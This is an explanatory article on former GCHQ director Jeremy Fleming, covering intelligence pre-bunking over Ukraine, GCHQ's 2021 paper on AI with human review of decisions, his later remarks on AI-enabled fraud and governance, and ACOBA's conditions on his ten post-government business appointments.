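### Pre-bunking and the Today programme

Pre-bunking means publishing intelligence about a false story before an adversary spreads it, so that the audience has a reason to doubt the story when it arrives. When an agency learns that a hostile government is preparing a pretext, officials declassify enough to describe it without exposing the source. Western governments released intelligence on "false flag" operations meant to give Russia an excuse to invade Ukraine. They later released intelligence on what Fleming described as Russian plans to falsely accuse Ukraine of using chemical weapons. In Canberra he called the pace and scale of these releases unprecedented and welcomed them "unreservedly".

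He soon became more cautious about how well they worked. In March he stressed that 141 countries had condemned the invasion in a United Nations vote. In August he said Putin had lost the information war in Ukraine and the West, but that many of the world's most populous countries had not supported the UN motion.

Fleming returned to the subject on 29 December 2022 as guest editor of BBC Radio 4's morning news programme, Today. The station's *Sir Jeremy Fleming Guest Edits Today* gives the theme as data and trust, and lists the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and the Olympic sailor Ben Ainslie among the guests. He also interviewed Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence, who had led the American effort to release intelligence. According to Forces News' *Ukraine marks 'sea change' in use of secret intelligence*, Fleming acknowledged that much of the world had not "completely bought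 into" the Western side of the argument. Haines said the releases had "basically no impact" in Russia and little in countries that had already accepted the Russian account.

Both had reasons to present the policy as a success, which makes their admissions somewhat more credible. Neither gave figures for its effect in the West. Haines's explanation was that people who already distrust a government are hard to persuade, which suggests that pre-bunking depends on the publisher's existing credibility. A warning that turned out to be wrong would reduce that credibility. King's College London's *Why are governments sharing intelligence on the Ukraine war with the public* noted that Fleming's public reflections had not addressed the risks of releasing intelligence in this way.

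The guest editing attracted more criticism than anything he said on air. Emma Briant, a propaganda researcher at Bard College, found it "horrifying" that an intelligence agency should have editorial control of a BBC news programme. Rory Cormac, who studies covert action at the University of Nottingham, would have accepted an interview but thought that letting a serving intelligence chief edit the programme would feed myths about the BBC. Ed Targett, writing in the technology publication The Stack, objected that Fleming had told listeners he was "very confident" in the oversight system only weeks after the Intelligence and Security Committee had complained that the agencies were missing its deadlines.

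Fleming replied that the agencies had a responsibility to talk about trust and help the public understand their work. Targett conceded that outsiders could not tell which of the seven organisations the committee oversees was most at fault. The objection to the format is harder to answer, because Fleming could have made the same case as a guest.

### AI while he was Director

Fleming wrote the foreword to GCHQ's public paper on its approach to AI, which is dated 25 February 2021 according to Northumbria University's *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*. He recalled asking to meet some of the agency's best data scientists soon after his appointment, and said AI would be central to GCHQ's future ability to protect the country. He also asked how to keep AI from reproducing existing discrimination, and said the paper could only begin a conversation.

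GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* proposed four main uses for AI. It could improve cyber security by spotting unusual activity on networks and helping to trace malicious programs to their source. It could help counter child sexual abuse by looking for grooming in chat rooms, connecting an offender's disguised accounts and sparing analysts from viewing some of the worst material. It could map trafficking networks and follow their money. It could also help counter disinformation by checking claims, detecting deepfakes and finding the "troll farms" behind false accounts, so that GCHQ or its partners could mount operations against them.

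The main limit was that humans would make the decisions. GCHQ called this "augmented intelligence", in which software collects and flags information but an analyst reviews it before anyone acts. Staff would have to show that any intrusion into privacy was necessary and proportionate, both when training a system on operational data and when using it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, an independent watchdog, could audit those assessments. GCHQ also promised an ethical code of practice for its developers and a way to refer difficult cases upwards.

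GCHQ made an exception for cyber defence, pointing out that few analysts would want a firewall to wait for a human before blocking an attack. It was firmer about predictions about individuals, where it said that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make independent decisions. The word "yet" makes that limit partly a judgement about the technology of 2021, which GCHQ could revise as the technology improved.

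Critics writing for about:intel objected that GCHQ had put ethics ahead of an explicit human rights approach. They argued that ethics can inform thinking about AI but is not a governance framework. GCHQ did discuss human rights law, the source of the necessity and proportionality tests, at some length. But the new code was an internal policy, which people outside the agency cannot easily enforce.

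Fleming briefed the Cabinet on AI on 18 April 2023, a few weeks before he left GCHQ, alongside the government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean. McGrath (2023), in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*, reported that Downing Street gave little detail of what he said, but described the briefing as a "clear-eyed look" at the potential for "things like disinformation". Ministers agreed that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation, but Fleming's own advice on this is unknown. When reporters asked about an existential threat to humanity, the Prime Minister's spokesman said the government was well aware of the risks of artificial general intelligence. Two years earlier, GCHQ had described computers with general intelligence as science fiction for now.

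### AI since he left office

Fleming discussed AI in much more detail in the 2026 podcast. He called it an "accelerant" that lets criminals and hostile states do familiar things faster, more convincingly and in more languages. He gave the example of Japan, where he often works. The language barrier once protected people there from some foreign attackers, but large language models have removed much of that protection.

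He expected highly personalised fraud to come next. A friend might ignore a text asking for £50 because of a lost wallet, but send £500 if the message described that morning's journey from Teddington and the awkward questions in the interview. Anyone with access to a person's diary and other data could write such messages, and AI could produce them for a whole population. Fleming thought crime and fraud on this scale were much nearer than biological weapons or attacks that cut off electricity, and that public debate focused too much on the "sci-fi end". He still wanted governments to watch chemical and biological risks, and said this was partly why Britain had an AI security institute.

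He said that 600,000 British businesses had suffered some kind of cyber attack in the previous year, against about 200 prosecutions under the Computer Misuse Act. These figures help to explain his priorities. Most of the attacks need not have involved AI, so the figures show the scale of the existing problem and how rarely it reaches the courts, but not how much AI will add to it.

On economic policy, Fleming said Britain should spend "the marginal pound" on adopting AI well rather than waste time trying to recreate OpenAI or Anthropic. He did not think sovereignty required Europe to own every layer of the technology, and he expected later generations of AI to leave openings for new competitors. He also wanted much more public education, because the change was coming "in years, not decades".

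Fleming's strongest call was for global governance of AI, through an alliance of like-minded countries or an agreement that began with just a few. He thought an established multilateral body was a less likely route. Without such governance, he said, governments would one day see the technology do something they disliked and have to rush to catch up. He said he was deliberately avoiding the word "regulation", though regulation might be part of it.

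Rory Stewart, one of the hosts, asked whether this was because Fleming worked for technology companies. In the Singju Post's transcript, the answer is "I'm working for tech", after which the other host, Alastair Campbell, joked that he was a quantum physicist. The reply could be a frank admission, a joke or a badly transcribed denial. The transcript is unofficial and appears to attribute a line in the hosts' discussion after the interview to Fleming, so the wording is weak evidence of his motives.

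Better evidence comes from earlier in the interview, when he called regulation and legislation "the last resort" and said that standards and international agreements should come first. He made a similar case for standards in 2021, while still at GCHQ, so his later jobs did not create the preference. But in 2021 he was mainly worried about China's influence over technology, and he also supported using legal powers against hostile investment. How tightly to regulate AI companies is a different question, and his employers have an obvious interest in the answer.

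Officials have since put more emphasis on some dangers that Fleming ranked lower. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The centre blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit. That supports Fleming's argument for stronger defences and his complaint that badly designed internet protocols from thirty years ago are still in use. The warning fits less well with his view that attacks on essential services were a more distant concern than fraud.

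In her December speech, Metreweli made a point similar to Fleming's "accelerant" remark, saying that technology was speeding up every threat and making deception easy. She went further than Fleming by warning that increasingly available autonomous tools, trained at a time of international tension, could bring "unprecedented danger". Fleming's examples in February were all of people using AI to attack or defraud others.

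## Jobs after government: the published advice letters and company announcements

Fleming left GCHQ in May 2023. Over the next year he took ten paid roles, most of them advisory, at companies in finance, technology and security. For each he had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which applied the Business Appointment Rules to the most senior former ministers and officials. ACOBA's letters, which are unusually detailed for a career like his, describe the work he planned to do, his dealings with each company while in office, and his former department's opinion of the move. His later jobs are known mainly from company announcements, which give much less detail.

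### How the Rules worked

The Rules are meant to stop companies rewarding officials for past favours or buying inside knowledge and access. Fleming applied separately for each job. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2023) for the payments company Mastercard shows the usual sequence.

Fleming said the role was to advise Mastercard's board and executives on emerging trends, geopolitics and technology. He told ACOBA that he had not met the company officially while in service, had taken no decisions affecting it, and would have no contact with government in the job. The Cabinet Office thought he might have information relevant to Mastercard, but saw no significant concern. The National Security Secretariat, which supports ministers on security policy, had no concerns.

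Six members of ACOBA considered whether the job could look like a reward for something he had done in office, whether his knowledge could give Mastercard an unfair advantage, and whether his contacts could give it unfair access to government. They dismissed the idea of a reward because he had made no decisions about the company, and the Treasury, not GCHQ, is responsible for regulating it. They took the other risks more seriously, noting that a former Director of GCHQ has sensitive information that could benefit "the vast majority of potential employers".

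ACOBA's answer was a waiting period and a set of conditions. The wait was three months from leaving office, the norm for permanent secretaries. It could only delay the first few jobs, since it had run out by the end of August 2023. The conditions lasted longer:

- Fleming must not use or disclose privileged information from his time in Crown service.
- For two years from his last day in service, he must not lobby the UK government for Mastercard, or use his government contacts to influence policy or win it business.
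- For the same two years, he must not advise Mastercard on any bid or contract relating directly to the UK government's work.

The ban on using privileged information has no end date. ACOBA defined such information as non-public official material that Fleming could see because of his government job. It defined lobbying as any communication with ministers, civil servants or other public office holders, "wherever it takes place", intended to influence a decision, policy or contract in the employer's interest. The two-year conditions also covered Mastercard's parent companies, subsidiaries, partners and clients.

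Fleming had to tell ACOBA when he started work, and might have to apply again if the role changed. ACOBA published its letter only after he had taken up the job or it had been announced, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. Publication could also be slow. Quantexa (2023), a data analytics company, announced his appointment on 22 September 2023. ACOBA added the Quantexa letter to its website in the same update as one about the software company SandboxAQ. Dunton (2024) reports in *Former GCHQ boss takes up jobs with government contractors* that the SandboxAQ letter came out in the last week of March 2024.

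### The ten roles

| Company | Date of advice | Fleming's work | UK government contracts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC Capital Partners | July 2023 | Member of an advisory board for the leadership team | None | 3 |
| Mastercard | August 2023 | Adviser to the board and executives | None listed | 3 |
| Quantexa | August 2023 | Adviser to the chief executive and advisory board member | Three, worth between £362,000 and £3.2 million each | 3 |
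| Gallos | September 2023 | Chair of the advisory board | None listed | 4 |
| Planet Labs | November 2023 | Part-time adviser on global growth, geopolitics and data | Multi-year contract with the Rural Payments Agency | 4 |
| SandboxAQ | January 2024 | Adviser on strategy, geopolitics, technology and cyber | £1.8 million contract with the UK intelligence community | 4 |
| Mizuho International | March 2024 | Adviser to the leadership for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | None listed | 3 |
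| Swiss Re | April 2024 | Member of the Strategic Council | None listed | 3 |
| Nihon Cyber Defence | April 2024 | Adviser to the chief executive, also working with customers | None listed | 5 |
| Exponential-e | April 2024 | Chair of the Risk and Technology Committee | 98, some held through larger consortiums | 3 |

The dates come from the letters, except those for Swiss Re and Nihon, which come from ACOBA's summary page, *Fleming, Jeremy*. That page is not very reliable. It dates the Mastercard advice to July instead of August, and its entries for Nihon, Swiss Re and Mizuho all describe applications to work for Exponential-e.

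Four of the ten companies had contracts with the UK government, though none had a direct contract with GCHQ. Exponential-e had 98 government contracts, but ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2024) for the company describes much of the work as installing Wi-Fi networks or cloud technology in departments. Fleming said the company's chief executive had approached him after he left GCHQ, and that he would play no part in bids for government contracts.

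Dunton reported that Planet Labs, an American satellite imaging company, was part of a £20 million space partnership with the UK Space Agency. According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2023) for Planet Labs, that sum was the agency's investment in a fund for organisations from across the world. The company's own contract was to monitor the environment by satellite for the Rural Payments Agency, and ACOBA did not state its value.

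Fleming had met Planet Labs' chief executive at a technology conference in 2022, and visited the company's headquarters that December on a programme organised through the British consulate in San Francisco. He said nobody discussed commercial or policy matters during the visit. ACOBA saw a low risk that the job might look like a reward, because he had made no decisions about the company.

The finance jobs raised fewer questions about contracts. According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2023) for the role at CVC, an investment manager with €133 billion of assets, the Cabinet Office confirmed that government had no relationship with the company. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2024) for Mizuho, a Japanese banking group, describes Fleming's role as advising on strategy, security risks and the effects of new technology, with no formal responsibility for governance.

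Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, was more closely related to his old work because its business includes cyber insurance. ACOBA (2024) recorded that he had met the company at a conference in 2019. He had also met the wider insurance industry twice about developing the cyber insurance market. GCHQ and the Cabinet Office knew of no specific information that would give Swiss Re an unfair advantage, and ACOBA imposed only the standard conditions.

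### From three conditions to five

ACOBA had treated Mastercard as having no direct overlap with Fleming's old job. SandboxAQ was closer to that job. It works on AI and quantum technologies and began inside Alphabet, Google's parent company. While he was Director, Fleming met SandboxAQ twice to discuss those technologies, and he also met many of its competitors.

The £1.8 million contract supported some work relevant to GCHQ, but another part of the intelligence community owned and ran it. GCHQ told ACOBA that neither it nor Fleming had been responsible for buying or managing the service, and that no material decision had followed from his two meetings. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2024) for SandboxAQ therefore concluded there was no reason to see the job as a reward for anything he had done in office.

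That conclusion is reasonable if the account is accurate, since Fleming had made no decision for the company to reward. But ACOBA relied on information from him and the agency he had led, and mentions no inquiries of its own in its letter.

GCHQ said Fleming would have received high-level insights into competitors' intellectual property and sensitive commercial information, but argued that the field was moving so quickly that this knowledge would have lost much of its value by late 2023. ACOBA gave weight to the eight months since he had left, and added a fourth condition. For two years from his last day in service, he must not lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for SandboxAQ.

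Nihon Cyber Defence is a Japanese company that helps organisations recover from cyber attacks. Fleming had not met with the company while in office, and it had no commercial relationship with GCHQ, although the NCSC had certified it for incident response. But he was going to accompany its teams when they worked with customers, mainly in Japan, and ACOBA did not know who those customers would be. They might want advice on something he had handled as Director, or be organisations he had dealt with.

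GCHQ and the Cabinet Office recommended an extra restriction, which the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments added to the four conditions it had applied in the SandboxAQ case. It barred Fleming for two years from advising Nihon or its clients on policy or operational matters for which he had been specifically responsible. It also covered work involving companies or organisations with which he had a relationship as Director.

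These cases suggest that ACOBA adjusted its conditions to the job, although the pattern is not perfect. It applied the fourth condition to Gallos, which invests in security start-ups, in September 2023, before it advised on SandboxAQ, and to Planet Labs in November, so the restrictions were not simply getting tighter over time. Exponential-e had only three conditions, even though the departments had noted that it worked in communications technology and security, fields in which Fleming had held some operational responsibility.

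ACOBA may have added the fourth condition to cover contacts outside the UK government. Planet Labs wanted help to grow its global business, SandboxAQ aimed for a global presence, and Nihon wanted Fleming to meet customers. Exponential-e's government work was in Britain, where the standard bans on lobbying and advising on bids already applied. However, ACOBA did not give this reason, and it did not add the condition for Mizuho, where his role was also international.

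### Later appointments

Oxford Quantum Circuits (OQC), a British quantum computing company, announced on 19 May 2025 that Fleming was joining its board. The two-year restrictions in ACOBA's letters ended that month. ACOBA's summary page gives only the month he left GCHQ, May 2023, so the restrictions may have expired just before or just after the announcement.

In the press release carried by The Quantum Insider, OQC said that it and another company, Riverlane, had won a UK government tender to develop a testbed for correcting errors in quantum computers. OQC also credited Fleming with leading the response to the 2005 London bombings. That claim, like the company's claim about the founding of the NCSC, goes further than the official record.

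In October 2025 the British drone company StirlingX named Fleming chairman, about five months after the two-year restrictions ended. StirlingX makes drones and data analysis systems for defence, infrastructure and commercial customers, and wants to sell to Britain and its allies. According to UKTN's *StirlingX names former GCHQ director as chairman*, Fleming said autonomous drones would "transform the battlefield" and provide intelligence in real time.

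The OQC and StirlingX posts are more senior than most of his first ten. He had told ACOBA that he would have no governance responsibilities at Mizuho, Swiss Re or Exponential-e, whereas a board member normally shares responsibility for running the company.

Fleming has also joined the Public Sector Advisory Board of Duality Technologies, which develops technology that lets organisations work together on sensitive data while protecting privacy. In its announcement, the company presented his appointment as a way to speed up the use of such technology by governments and regulated industries.

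Companies have more reason to announce a former intelligence chief's arrival than his departure, so some of Fleming's announced appointments may have ended. Planet Labs still listed him on its defence and intelligence advisory board in July 2026. The other members included Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and Tod Wolters, a former NATO commander in Europe. The board advises on products for national security and intelligence customers, which is closer to Fleming's old field than the general business advice he described to ACOBA in 2023.

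### Enforcement and the use of general skills

Critics of ACOBA long complained that it could not enforce its advice, and Fleming's letters show why. ACOBA reminded him that former Crown servants must follow its advice, but made it his "personal responsibility to manage the propriety of any appointment". It set no penalty for breaking a condition and described no system for checking his compliance. His duty of confidentiality was stronger because the Official Secrets Acts also apply to secret information, but the letters cited no similar criminal law for the bans on lobbying and on advising about bids.

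Outsiders could not easily check either. Fleming had told ACOBA that his Mastercard job would involve no contact with the government. When the company announced his appointment, it said he would work on cyber, intelligence and security strategy "while also adding to public policy initiatives", according to FF News' *Mastercard Names Former Head of UK’s Government Communications Headquarters*. Both statements can be true, because Mastercard operates in many countries and someone can work on policy without speaking to British officials. But a reader of the letter and the announcement could not tell what the limits of his work were.

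The argument for letting former officials take such jobs is that much of what they offer is ordinary expertise. In ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on Gallos, the members agreed that it would be wrong to stop Fleming from making general use of his skills and experience in security technology, provided the conditions dealt with the risks. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* on Quantexa, the Cabinet Office said that Fleming undoubtedly had a deep understanding of technology and its relation to national security, but that much of this was general skill and experience.

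This is a strong argument against a blanket ban. Fleming had spent thirty years in intelligence and security, and a rule that kept him away from everything he knew about would have left him very little work. He had defended such moves to the Intelligence and Security Committee while he was Director. But expertise and privileged information are hard to separate. His sense of how a hostile state chooses its targets is part of his expertise, but some of it must come from secret reports, and a company paying for his judgement benefits from both. A waiting period helps more when the information goes out of date quickly, as GCHQ said it did in quantum technology, than when it stays useful for a long time.

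Dunton's article for Civil Service World pointed out the government links of three of Fleming's new employers and described them as "government contractors" in the headline. It did not quote anyone who objected to his appointments. Dunton wrote that ACOBA's documents "endorse" Fleming's plans, although ACOBA stated in each letter that its advice was not an endorsement. Before Fleming left GCHQ, the Intelligence and Security Committee had called for more scrutiny of former senior staff in general.

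ACOBA closed on 12 October 2025, according to *Baugh, Simon*, the Civil Service Commission's page on another former official's case. The Commission took over ACOBA's work on senior officials, and the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over cases involving former ministers. The Commission's *Business Appointment Rules* page now lists published cases by name.

The new arrangements still depend heavily on the applicant. In April 2026 the First Civil Service Commissioner, Gisela Stuart (2026), wrote a letter about a job for Lieutenant General Stuart Skeates, a former director general at the Home Office. She said that civil servants must follow the Commission's advice, but that Skeates was personally responsible for the propriety of any appointment. The Commission would publish the letter once he had taken up the job.
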